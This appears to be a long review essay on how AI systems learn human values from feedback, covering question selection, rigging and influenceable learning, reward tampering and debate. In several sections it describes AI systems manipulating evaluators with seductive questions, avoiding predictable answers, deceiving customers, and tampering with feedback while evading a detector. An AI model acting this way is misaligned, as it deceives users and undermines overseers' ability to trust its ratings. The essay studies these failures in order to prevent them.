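| Information gain if users never erred | 1 bit | 2 bits |

A system that assumes perfect answers picks the question with four samples, because it expects 2 bits of information from it and only 1 from the simpler question. It gets less information than the simpler question would have given, and it becomes certain of a conclusion that is wrong 40 percent of the time.

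A question that gives the assistant more information can still lead to a worse decision at first. If the assistant can ask only once, showing the four samples is the better choice, since it will then write the right summary 60 percent of the time. If it asks only about length, it must guess between plain and technical, and it is right 47.5 percent of the time. Simple questions work better when there is time for two. If the assistant also asks "plain or technical?", with the same accuracy, it gets both right about 90 percent of the time. Showing the four samples twice still leaves it at 60 percent, because when the two answers differ it cannot tell which is correct.

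A question also wastes the user's time if the assistant would write the same summary whatever the user replied, however uncertain the assistant was. A clarifying question is worth asking when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs the burden of the interruption. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel "the Tuesday meeting" when there are two, and the assistant is 80 percent sure which one the user means. If a wrong cancellation takes 30 minutes to repair, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average, so a question that takes half a minute is clearly worthwhile. If the assistant is 99 percent sure and the repair takes 10 minutes, guessing wastes only 6 seconds on average, so the question isn't worth asking.

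### Easy questions and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues were responding to a popular method called volume removal, which looks for the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about what a person wants. They proved that it can favour a question with two identical options. Someone shown the same robot movement twice picks each one half the time, whatever their preferences. The method halves the weight of every hypothesis and counts this as removing half of the total, although their relative likelihoods are unchanged. In practice the search usually stops at a different question, but often one that is hard to answer. A robot learning how fast to move might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

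The researchers compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those answers. The groups were small, but in these tests the robot did not learn less from the easier questions.

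Letting people answer "about equal" also helped. In simulations it reduced wrong answers, and robots learned faster with it. The disease problem shows why this option might matter with people, since someone who has no clear preference but must choose can be swayed by the wording.

The weakness of the method is its definition of an easy question. Like most systems of this kind, it assumes that people err more when two options are close in value and rarely when they are far apart. Someone who is confidently and consistently wrong does not fit that pattern. Many of those who chose differently under the two wordings may have found the disease problem easy, and a system whose model of people left out the framing effect would score it as an excellent question. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person. The method protects against hesitation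 and random slips, which make an ability less reliable, but does little about the errors that make an ability insecure.

Every question also takes time, and Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier findings that robots which ask difficult questions frustrate their users. They therefore subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that, under their assumptions, the system should stop asking once even the best remaining question has negative net value. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an answer is never expected to add more information later than at the start.

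In the summary example, suppose that a question must add at least 0.3 bits to justify interrupting the user. Each of the two simple questions adds 0.71 bits, so both are worth asking. Asking about length again would then add only 0.17 bits, so the assistant should stop. Even the 0.17 figure assumes that the user's slips are independent.

To use the rule, someone must decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's attention is worth. Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favoured questions whose options differ mainly in one respect, on the theory that such comparisons are easier to interpret. They set its overall level using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, and the system stopped asking questions close to the best point. Unlike simulated users, though, real people can get bored or start clicking at random. Their later answers are then less informative and more burdensome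 to give, and a system that kept assuming 95 percent accuracy would ask questions for too long.

### Whom to ask

Systems trained on human ratings usually treat them as if they all came from one person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that three well-known projects made this assumption even though their raters and researchers disagreed with one another 23 to 37 percent of the time. They propose that a learner should decide at each step whether to act or to ask, and which of several teachers to ask. Each teacher has a cost and a level of accuracy, β. The probability that a teacher prefers option i to option j is

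1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of i − value of j))).

A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better option.

A less accurate teacher is sometimes the better one to ask. In one of their examples, a system recommends conferences to a student based on how relevant the papers are. Benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1. If application papers are worth 8, the system should recommend a conference that consists mostly of them, but if they are worth 6, another conference is slightly better. An expert with β = 50 would prefer application papers to benchmark papers essentially every time in both cases, so the expert's answers cannot show which value is right. A teacher with β = 0.5 would prefer them 82 percent of the time if they were worth 8 and 62 percent if they were worth 6, so the frequency of this teacher's mistakes shows how large the difference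 in value is.

This works only if the answers have a suitable amount of noise and the noise follows the formula. In the researchers' example, the noisier teacher has β = 0.01 and would prefer application papers either 50.7 or 50.2 percent of the time. Telling those rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers. If a teacher undervalued application papers out of habit, the system would wrongly treat the habit as information about the papers' worth.

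Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated versions of this task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. It earned more than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, and it estimated the papers' relevance more accurately. That comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the fixed methods relied on the teacher with β = 0.01. In a fairer test, a version of the new method that chose its teacher earned consistently more than a version that got a random teacher. The version with the random teacher usually failed to find the best conference.

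In another simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of different cost and accuracy, and the system had to find the best vaccine while keeping infections low. A method that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average, probably because it avoided testing costs, but it never learned which vaccine worked best. So a system judged only on its immediate results can look better if it doesn't ask its teachers anything.

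Choosing the question and the teacher together should work even better. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses both at once, so a medical conversation, for example, can go to someone who knows medicine. It reports more accurate reward estimates than methods that choose only the question, only the teacher, or at random.

Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. When people have different values, choosing the most informative teacher also means choosing whose values count. The choice must also not depend on who gives the highest scores, because a system that could pick teachers for their approval could easily find gullible users like those in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

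### Asking about things that have not happened

People can judge only what a system shows them, and a system in training may never meet the situations that matter most. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a program invent situations and ask about those. It first learned to predict how its surroundings change when it acts. It then searched for an imagined sequence of events that maximised

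usefulness of the question + λ × log(probability of the sequence).

The second term keeps the imagined events realistic, and λ sets how much this matters. The researchers used four kinds of question, built from imagined behaviour that

- several versions of the reward model disagreed about
- the reward model scored very highly
- the reward model scored very badly
- was unlike anything the person had already judged.

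Questions about behaviour that a reward model scores highly are especially relevant because selection favours whatever the model overrates. This method picks the highest-scoring behaviour from imagined examples and shows it to a person before the system acts on it. In a simulated navigation task, the program had to reach a goal without entering a trap that it rarely came near in training. Programs that asked only about their real experience never learned that the trap was bad, and they failed 75 percent of the time when they later had to start close to it. The program that asked hypothetical questions learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered the trap.

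Simulated users who always knew the true reward gave all the answers. Real people would find some of the questions hard, because imagined situations can be strange. The program did best in the navigation task when the researchers dropped the demand for realism, but in a car-racing game it did best when they enforced it fully. They suggest this was partly because unrealistic images are hard for a person to interpret. The realism setting therefore controls both how much the program could learn from a question and how far the question takes the person from familiar situations. If Dai is right that people judge sensibly only within a limited range of situations, a program that searches for informative hypotheticals will tend to ask about situations outside that range.

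*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) extended the method to three-dimensional simulated environments, where it led to about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. The method still needs people to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe situations when they see them. That is reasonable to expect when a robot might drive off a ledge, but people would not have recognised the problem with the robot hand in front of the camera. If a program had imagined that trick and shown it from the same angle, it would have received the same mistaken approval.

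### Asking once the consequences are visible

Many ratings are forecasts. Someone rating shopping advice they have just received has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing the evaluator what would happen next before asking for a rating. A language model simulates the consequences, because letting people suffer the real consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical.

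The simulator must not see the conversation. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution. A customer who believes this will rate the conversation highly. A simulator given the product's real features but not the chatbot's claims will report that the television lacks 8K, so the false claim no longer raises the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's words cannot affect those mistakes.

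That argument is right that a chatbot cannot make the simulator more wrong, but the chatbot can still steer customers towards products whose results the simulator happens to overrate. Training would reward it for doing so, through the same selection effect that rewards an evaluator's errors.

Liang and colleagues trained small open models to give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but made their outcomes worse. Training on ratings given after the customers saw the simulated outcomes improved both.

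They then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people, who received a requirement such as 8K resolution and had to decide what to buy, if anything. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the item. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable purchase scored −1.

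| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings did not distinguish a chatbot that helped them from one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that the timing of a question matters. Real people judged the finished chatbots, but the ratings used in training came from a model.

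The outcome was also unusually easy to see, because participants learned within minutes whether a television had 8K resolution. Hindsight protects less against false beliefs that people keep, as some of the Claude users apparently did. People in the experiment who bought nothing also never learned what they had missed, so their feedback would not correct a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase, much as feedback did not correct the booking chatbot when it learned to discourage trips. A fuller simulation could show people the results of the choices they did not make, but then the simulator's errors would matter more.

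### How much to trust an intuitive answer

Some answers cannot be checked against an outcome. If a person finds an imagined future horrifying and cannot explain why, the learner has only that reaction to learn from. Christiano's precautions for this situation do not require knowing in advance which intuitions are faulty.

The simplest way to make a question careful is to vary its details. A learner can change the names, numbers, order and wording, and see whether the person reacts the same way. In the disease problem, switching from lives saved to deaths would be enough to expose the difficulty. Variation removes errors that depend on how the question is put, but it does not help when the central intuition is wrong.

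The learner can also check a case for reasons to distrust it before relying on anyone's response. It might ask whether the example involves very large numbers, physical disgust or a situation that nobody has experienced. It can use an abstract description, so that whoever checks the case does not have to experience the reaction it might provoke. The same idea leads to proposals for splitting hard questions among several people.

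The learner can also collect reactions to a range of similar cases and draw its conclusion from the pattern. If someone reacts strongly to one story about a simulated mind but is indifferent to nine others that differ only in trivial ways, this suggests that something in that one story caused the reaction. Finally, the learner should treat any single reaction as partial evidence. If a thought experiment convinces someone that an action is extraordinarily important, the learner should take the possibility seriously but not act as though it were settled.

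A simple calculation shows how much those two responses can differ. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed actions is extraordinarily important, and that people react strongly to 90 percent of those and to 5 percent of the rest. After one strong reaction, the probability that the action is important rises from 1 percent to about 15 percent. A second, independent strong reaction would raise it to 77 percent. But reactions to variants of one story are rarely independent, so after two of them the learner's estimate should stay much closer to 15 percent.

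These figures also assume that the cases arrived by chance. If a system searched through thousands of stories and presented the one that provoked the strongest reaction, people would react strongly whether or not the action was important. Their reaction would carry no information, so the probability should stay at 1 percent. A learner therefore has to know how the question was chosen, as well as how the person replied, to weigh the answer.

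## When asking changes the answer

A question directs attention, suggests what matters and sometimes supplies reasons for one of the answers, so a system that chooses its questions can partly determine the answers. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors, described an extreme case in which an AI system doesn't know whether a person values cake or death. The person says "cake" if the system asks a dull question and "death" if it asks a seductive one.

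A learner that assumes people are rational can explain both answers. The two questions created different situations, so the person may value death after a seductive question and cake after a dull one. Telling the learner to disregard its own questions doesn't help, because a spoken question is also a pattern of vibrations in the air, and the learner can conclude that the person's values depend on that pattern instead.

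Suppose the system earns 10 points for serving death if death is its goal, and 1 point for serving cake if cake is. The seductive question yields "death" 90 percent of the time, and the dull one yields "cake" 95 percent of the time. If the answer fixes the goal, the system expects

- from the seductive question, 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 9.1 points
- from the dull question, 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 points.

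The system therefore asks the seductive question. Framing effects can mislead a learner that happens to choose the wrong wording, but here the system chooses the misleading wording because of the result it produces.

A system can also gain by not asking. In *Cake, or death!*, an earlier version of the problem, an agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it considers the two goals equally likely. It also knows that its programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will make a cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, it still gives the two goals equal weight, and causing three deaths has an expected value of 1.5, so it avoids hearing an answer it can already predict. An agent can also gain by choosing whom to ask. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, 100 people would say "cake" and one would say "death", and the agent picks which of them to ask.

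*Cake, or death!* proposes a condition that would rule out all of these tricks. For every action the system could take, the probability it expects to assign to a goal being correct afterward must equal the probability it assigns now. A system that is 50 percent sure that cake is the correct goal may ask a question that settles the matter, but it must not be able to predict the answer.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

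Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned this condition into two definitions. A learning process is *riggable* if the goal the system can expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen, depends on how it acts. A process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning facts that the system cannot change, which means that

P(goal | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | history).

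A learning process is uninfluenceable if the world alone determines the goal, though the system's actions can reveal which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 to a would-be banker and 1 to a would-be doctor. If the parents always agree, the child only discovers what they both think, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

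In a third case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the goal. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* calls such processes unstable because they generally become riggable once the agent gains extra information. For example, a child who overheard the mother say "banker" could rig the outcome by asking her.

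Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong without any extra information. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and aims to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The odds of each goal remain even, but the program can now achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

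Riggable processes can make a system act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because the 10 points for becoming a banker, minus 1, are more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this flaw under some relabelling of its goals.

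Another test placed a simulated robot on a small grid, with money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south, and a parent on either side. When the robot knew both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money. It expected 4.9 points because its goal was still half banker, but it scored −0.1 by the goal either parent would have given it.

Their remedy is to base the goal on what would have happened under a fixed default course of action. They compare this to telling a system to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the system on. The system can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have held. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother. A robot whose goal was based on this default went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.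 When the parents' answers were unknown, the ordinary robot asked the father because he was nearer, and earned 2.45 on average by the mother's standard. The robot with the default walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

In these scores, the mother's answer counts as correct because the researchers made asking her the default. For cake and death, someone would have to make the dull question the default. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also say that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for developers, who will want to correct a system's mistakes about what people value.

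### Treating the answer as evidence

Some researchers thought nobody would build a system with the problem Armstrong described. In the comments on Armstrong's (2016) *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Christiano argued that value learning normally treats a person's values as fixed before the system first acts, and their answers as effects of those values. If the system doesn't model how its question changes the answer, it has no reason to choose the question for that effect, and if it does model this, it will discount the answer. Christiano wrote that he couldn't construct a Bayesian system between these two cases that would manipulate people.

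The cake example supports him. Suppose 5 percent of people really want death, everybody answers the dull question honestly, and 90 percent say "death" to the seductive question regardless of what they want. Serving someone the wrong thing is worth 0. A learner that knows all this expects 1.45 points from asking the dull question, as before. Answers to the seductive question give it no information about what someone wants, so it would serve cake whatever the answer and expect 0.95 points, the same as without asking. It therefore no longer has a reason to ask the seductive question.

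But if the learner wrongly believes that people answer both questions honestly, it expects 1.45 points from either and has no reason to prefer one. If it happens to ask the seductive question, it will serve death to 90 percent of people, and about 86 percent of all people will have wanted cake but been served death. The learner had no incentive to cause this, but a developer who compared several such learners by the points they reported would pick the one that asked seductive questions.

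Another participant in the discussion, jessicata, gave a similar example. A dose of heroin is worth 5 if a person likes heroin and −5 if they don't. The system assigns a 40 percent chance to their liking it, so the dose has an expected value of −1 and the system doesn't administer it. The system also assumes that the person's reports of whether they like heroin are 80 percent accurate, whether or not they have had any, so it predicts only a 44 percent chance that they would approve afterwards. That forecast is probably wrong, since heroin can create the craving, but the error gives the system no reason to administer the drug.

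Armstrong replied that he was allowing the system to predict the effect of the drug. A system that models people as rational will see that people ask for heroin after being forced to take it, and can infer that they always had a preference for heroin under those circumstances. Similarly, if someone at gunpoint says they are perfectly happy, such a system concludes that they enjoy being threatened.

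Both sides seem to be right about different things. The preference that Armstrong's system infers is a fixed fact, as Christiano requires, so the system is mistaken about that fact rather than rigging it. A learner that has concluded that people value death at 10 once they have heard a seductive question will expect about 9 points from asking it, however carefully it updates on evidence. Treating answers as evidence removes the incentive to rig, but removing the incentive to ask the question requires a response model that correctly describes how the question affects people. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the 2020 paper, makes the related point that even a process that starts with a prior and updates on evidence can let a system manipulate what it learns, because someone still has to specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences.

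### Rating one action while taking another

Most deployed systems are rewarded in training for good ratings and don't infer fixed values. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to protect such training without modeling the person. They give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks users how satisfied they are and learns to change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

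One method has the system draw two actions independently from the same policy. The system carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and updates the policy using only that rating. It therefore does not learn to favor an action for putting the supervisor in a generous mood.

Suppose that helping a user deserves a rating of 1 and flattering them deserves 0, but flattery adds 10 to whatever rating the user gives next. In ordinary training, flattery gets 10 and help gets 1. With decoupled approval, a system that flatters half the time raises the user's ratings of both by an average of 5, so help gets 6 and flattery gets 5. The difference is still 1, as it would be without any flattery. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering always adds the same amount, whatever the supervisor is rating, the average update to the policy is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

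They tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collects apples. The gap between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could improve its apparent score by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The table includes two versions of the approval methods, each using a different standard learning algorithm.

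| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
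| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent rate is probably how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better version of decoupled approval matched that rate. However, much of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from the approval signal itself, which already reflected an action's long-term consequences. The agent therefore needed to maximise only the next rating and had no reason to seek later chances to tamper.

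The detector failed in a similar way to the filters in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but one that had trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The approval in these tests came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, not from people. Its ratings are far better than those of most evaluators. Real supervisors would also have to rate actions that nobody carried out, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder.

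Uesato and colleagues consider their central assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. Suppose flattery added 10 only to ratings of flattery. If a system flattered half the time, the average rating would be 5 for flattery and 1 for help. If it flattered less than one time in ten, help would still have the higher average. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the protection holds when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

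The seductive question belongs with these harder cases because it makes death look better than cake, rather than making every option look better. If the change lasts, a single question can also distort many later ratings, so asking it rarely offers less protection. Decoupled approval is therefore more promising against a system that improves a supervisor's mood than against one that changes which options the supervisor prefers.

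### When there is no earlier preference to find

In the cases so far, the person already had a preference when the system asked. Psychologists who study *constructed preferences* argue that people often form a preference only when they have to express one, from whatever the question brings to mind. Preference reversals are the classic evidence. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, yet set a higher price on the second. People focus more on the odds when they choose and more on the money when they set a price.

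Other preferences are more stable. Someone who has eaten at the same two restaurants for years probably knows which they like better, and will say so under almost any wording. But for choices that are unfamiliar or finely balanced, there may be no fixed fact for an uninfluenceable process to learn. A designer could substitute another fact, such as what the person would say if a neutral questioner gave them a day to think. The system can't control that fact, so it has no incentive to rig the learning process. However, the designer's choice of a neutral questioner and a day to think partly determines the answer, and the person's existing preferences may not single out that choice as correct.

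Asking can also change what people do. In the *question-behaviour effect*, people become more likely to do something, such as vote or give blood, after someone asks whether they intend to. Reported effects tend to be small, and some studies find none, but even a small effect can mislead a system that learns by checking people's answers against their behaviour. Suppose 50 percent of patients would attend a health check if nobody asked them about it, and 54 percent would if somebody did. A system that asks everyone would record 54 percent attendance, with no sign that its question caused some of the visits. Developers can easily detect the difference by leaving a random group unasked. This comparison measures the average change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the question reminded people of something they already wanted or gave them a new wish.

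*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In its model, a person is always in some cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The same event may be good by the standards of one state and bad by those of another.

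One of their examples is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He values the first showing of conspiracy material at −100, but it changes him, and he values each later showing at 100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each showing, the total is zero after two showings and positive after three, so over any longer period it converts him. Bob would never have wanted this at the start, though he prefers it once he has changed.

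Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that a designer might give a system for such cases and found a flaw in each.

| The system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Each moment's value, as the person judges it at that moment | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Total value, as the person finally judges it | Ignores any objection that the person has lost by the end |
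| Total value, as the person judged it at the start | Resists later changes of mind, even good ones |
| Total value, as the person would have judged it had the system done nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their judgement, and can still influence them |
| Each moment's value, provided the system does not alter how the person develops | Often allows only inaction |
| The next moment's value alone | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
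| Total value by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone must decide which set is correct |
| Whatever no possible state of the person ranks below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They consider standard RLHF for language models closest to the second row, because evaluators judge a response after it has affected them.

Fixing the goal at the start, as an uninfluenceable process does, does not fully solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his later judgement. The system changes what he wants without trying to, because living as a poet turns him against that life.

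In the model, the system already knows what the person would want in every state and how each action would change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when the system has nothing left to learn. By asking more careful questions, a system can learn how a person's earlier and later preferences differ, but not which of them it should serve.

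### Telling information from manipulation

A system that is never allowed to change what people want can't teach them anything important. Carroll and colleagues say a system influences a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, a doctor who explains a drug's side effects and a salesman who lies about them both influence the patient. Students and therapy patients hope to be influenced in some way.

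The mathematics alone can't distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can look benign with a different story. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who dreads swimming lessons and comes to love them.

Their own proposal, the last row of the table, avoids the question of legitimacy by requiring *unambiguous desirability*. The system's behaviour must be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every state the person could reach. Asking the seductive question and serving death fails this test because the person, while still wanting cake, would rather the system did nothing, even if they are delighted once persuaded. But the test is demanding. A committed smoker might object to any conversation that could end in quitting, and under this test that objection alone would be enough to rule it out.

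Another test is whether people's final values depend sensitively on the values the system started with. According to *Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men*, they don't in an honest learning process. If a developer reverses the payoffs in the cake example, so that cake is worth 10 and death 1, the system that lets answers fix its goal expects 1.9 points from the seductive question and 9.55 from the dull one. It therefore switches questions, and the usual answer changes from "death" to "cake". A system that was only trying to find out what the person wanted would ask the same question under either set of payoffs.

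This test is attractive because developers can change a system's payoffs in a simulation, and they don't need to know what the person really values. It would also catch a system that gives only true information but selects what supports the answer its payoffs favour. But it can miss manipulation that doesn't depend on the payoffs. For example, a system that made its users content with anything would leave them in the same condition whatever its original payoffs were.

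Christiano's test for a bad argument is whether the person it convinced would still think they should have been convinced once they understood how it happened. A system could test its questions in a similar way, by disclosing why it chose a question and seeing whether the person keeps their answer. A patient who learns that the doctor mentioned side effects to change their mind will usually still think the side effects matter. But someone who learns that a system chose its wording because that wording yields "death" 90 percent of the time has good reason to withdraw their answer. The check is weakest where the influence has been most thorough, since a fully converted Bob may be grateful for the method as well as the result.

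People may also have views about how they are willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. Her first instruction is a preference about her own later preferences, which their model can express only indirectly. They suggest that letting people judge the change from one set of preferences to another might better capture legitimacy and personal autonomy. A system that did this would have to ask Alice, before her preferences begin to change, which kinds of persuasion she accepts and whether she may later revoke her instruction. Her answers would considerably narrow the range of acceptable influence, but the wording of the questions could also sway her.

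## Splitting hard questions into parts and letting AI systems argue

A carefully worded question may still go to someone who is easy to mislead about its subject. Christiano and others have proposed that each person judge a small piece of an answer instead of the whole, or decide between two AI systems that argue about the answer.

### Splitting a message so that nobody reads all of it

Repeating a judgement adds little security, so Christiano proposes security amplification, which combines people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. In his method, meta-execution, no member sees the whole input.

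Suppose someone has to decide whether to act on a message without reading it. They know only that it is a list of sentences, and they decide what to ask about each one. Another person handles a single sentence, which they receive as a list of words they can't see. Other people each see one word and answer questions about its meaning. From these answers, the person handling the sentence might build a description such as "the claim that [x] has property [y]", where each bracket refers to something another person understands. The first person can then use this description to reason about the claim.

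The attacker writes the message, but what each member sees also depends on how the others have processed it, and they try not to pass on anything that could cause a failure. For example, if the message contains a phrase that makes a judge fail, no member reads the whole phrase. The attacker would have to make the group likely to put the phrase together itself, even though its members vary their wording at random to prevent this.

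Processing everything word by word would be slow, so Christiano spreads the work over several rounds. A group of people handles single sentences by splitting them into words. Developers train an AI system to imitate that group. Copies of the system then form a new group, which handles long messages by splitting them into sentences. He requires each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If finding an attack takes 100 million tries at the start and each round doubles this, an attacker needs about 100 trillion tries after 20 rounds. If each round only adds another 100 million, the total is 2.1 billion, which is far easier for an automated search.

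The process would remove only the weaknesses that came from people. Developers would have to deal separately with those that the learning method introduces.

### Why small pieces might be safer

Christiano's essay *universality and security amplification* gives a reason to expect that splitting helps. He measures the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a person making up queries at random would produce Q. A query is simple if somebody would be fairly likely to think of it. If the group can break every query into pieces that are simpler than the simplest attack on a person, no member ever meets an attack.

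A piece of a question is simpler than the whole question if many different questions could have produced it. "When did [a] happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, and a person who sees only the piece can't tell which. Christiano calculates that if each question splits into 16 pieces, a piece is simpler than the question it came from as long as no single question accounts for more than 1 in 32 of the ways the piece could arise.

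This would protect people even against a search guided by their approval, like the one that found a bad message in 20 flips. If every piece simple enough to reach a person is safe, their approval can't guide the search to a harmful one.

Christiano also thinks developers could test whether simple queries are safe. He estimates that ten people each inventing a query every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, and that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people choosing queries at random, so a team could check the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He would feel fairly safe if the group's members only ever saw queries of that complexity, and quite unsafe if the number were 10^30. He doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These figures are guesses, and the test works only if somebody recognises an attack when it succeeds.

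### What splitting loses

Dai pointed out that some abilities work only on the whole input. A fluent translator has a feel for French but can use it only by reading the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that splitting loses these abilities and would still keep dividing questions into smaller parts, although the group's translations would get worse until the best it could do was advise consulting a dictionary. He leaves open whether a group with such limited members could still solve arbitrarily hard problems. Losing these abilities could be serious for a system that is learning what people value, since a person may need to see all of an outcome to sense that it would be dreadful.

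Splitting a question into parts can also lose its purpose. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues in which an AI system divided tasks into parts and gave some of them to people. This helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

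A group of sensible people may not act sensibly as a whole. In Christiano's example, one member asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions seem harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues a possibly mistaken account of someone's values as hard as it can. He says members would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that this is an open theoretical problem.

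Persuasive arguments are the hardest case. A group can examine an argument abstractly by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and if one step is convincing only because of a trick inside it, a later round can split that step. But Christiano could not rule out a false argument that stays convincing at every level of review. Such an argument would limit how much the method could achieve, because further rounds would not make it any harder to find.

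He later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. The complexity argument is still a useful account of what a defence would have to achieve, but meta-execution is not a working method.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Most parts of a long answer are undisputed, so a judge could save effort by examining only the disputed ones. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend different answers and a judge decides which system has given the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

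Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now has to check only a version number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies mathematically how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that the number can be very small.

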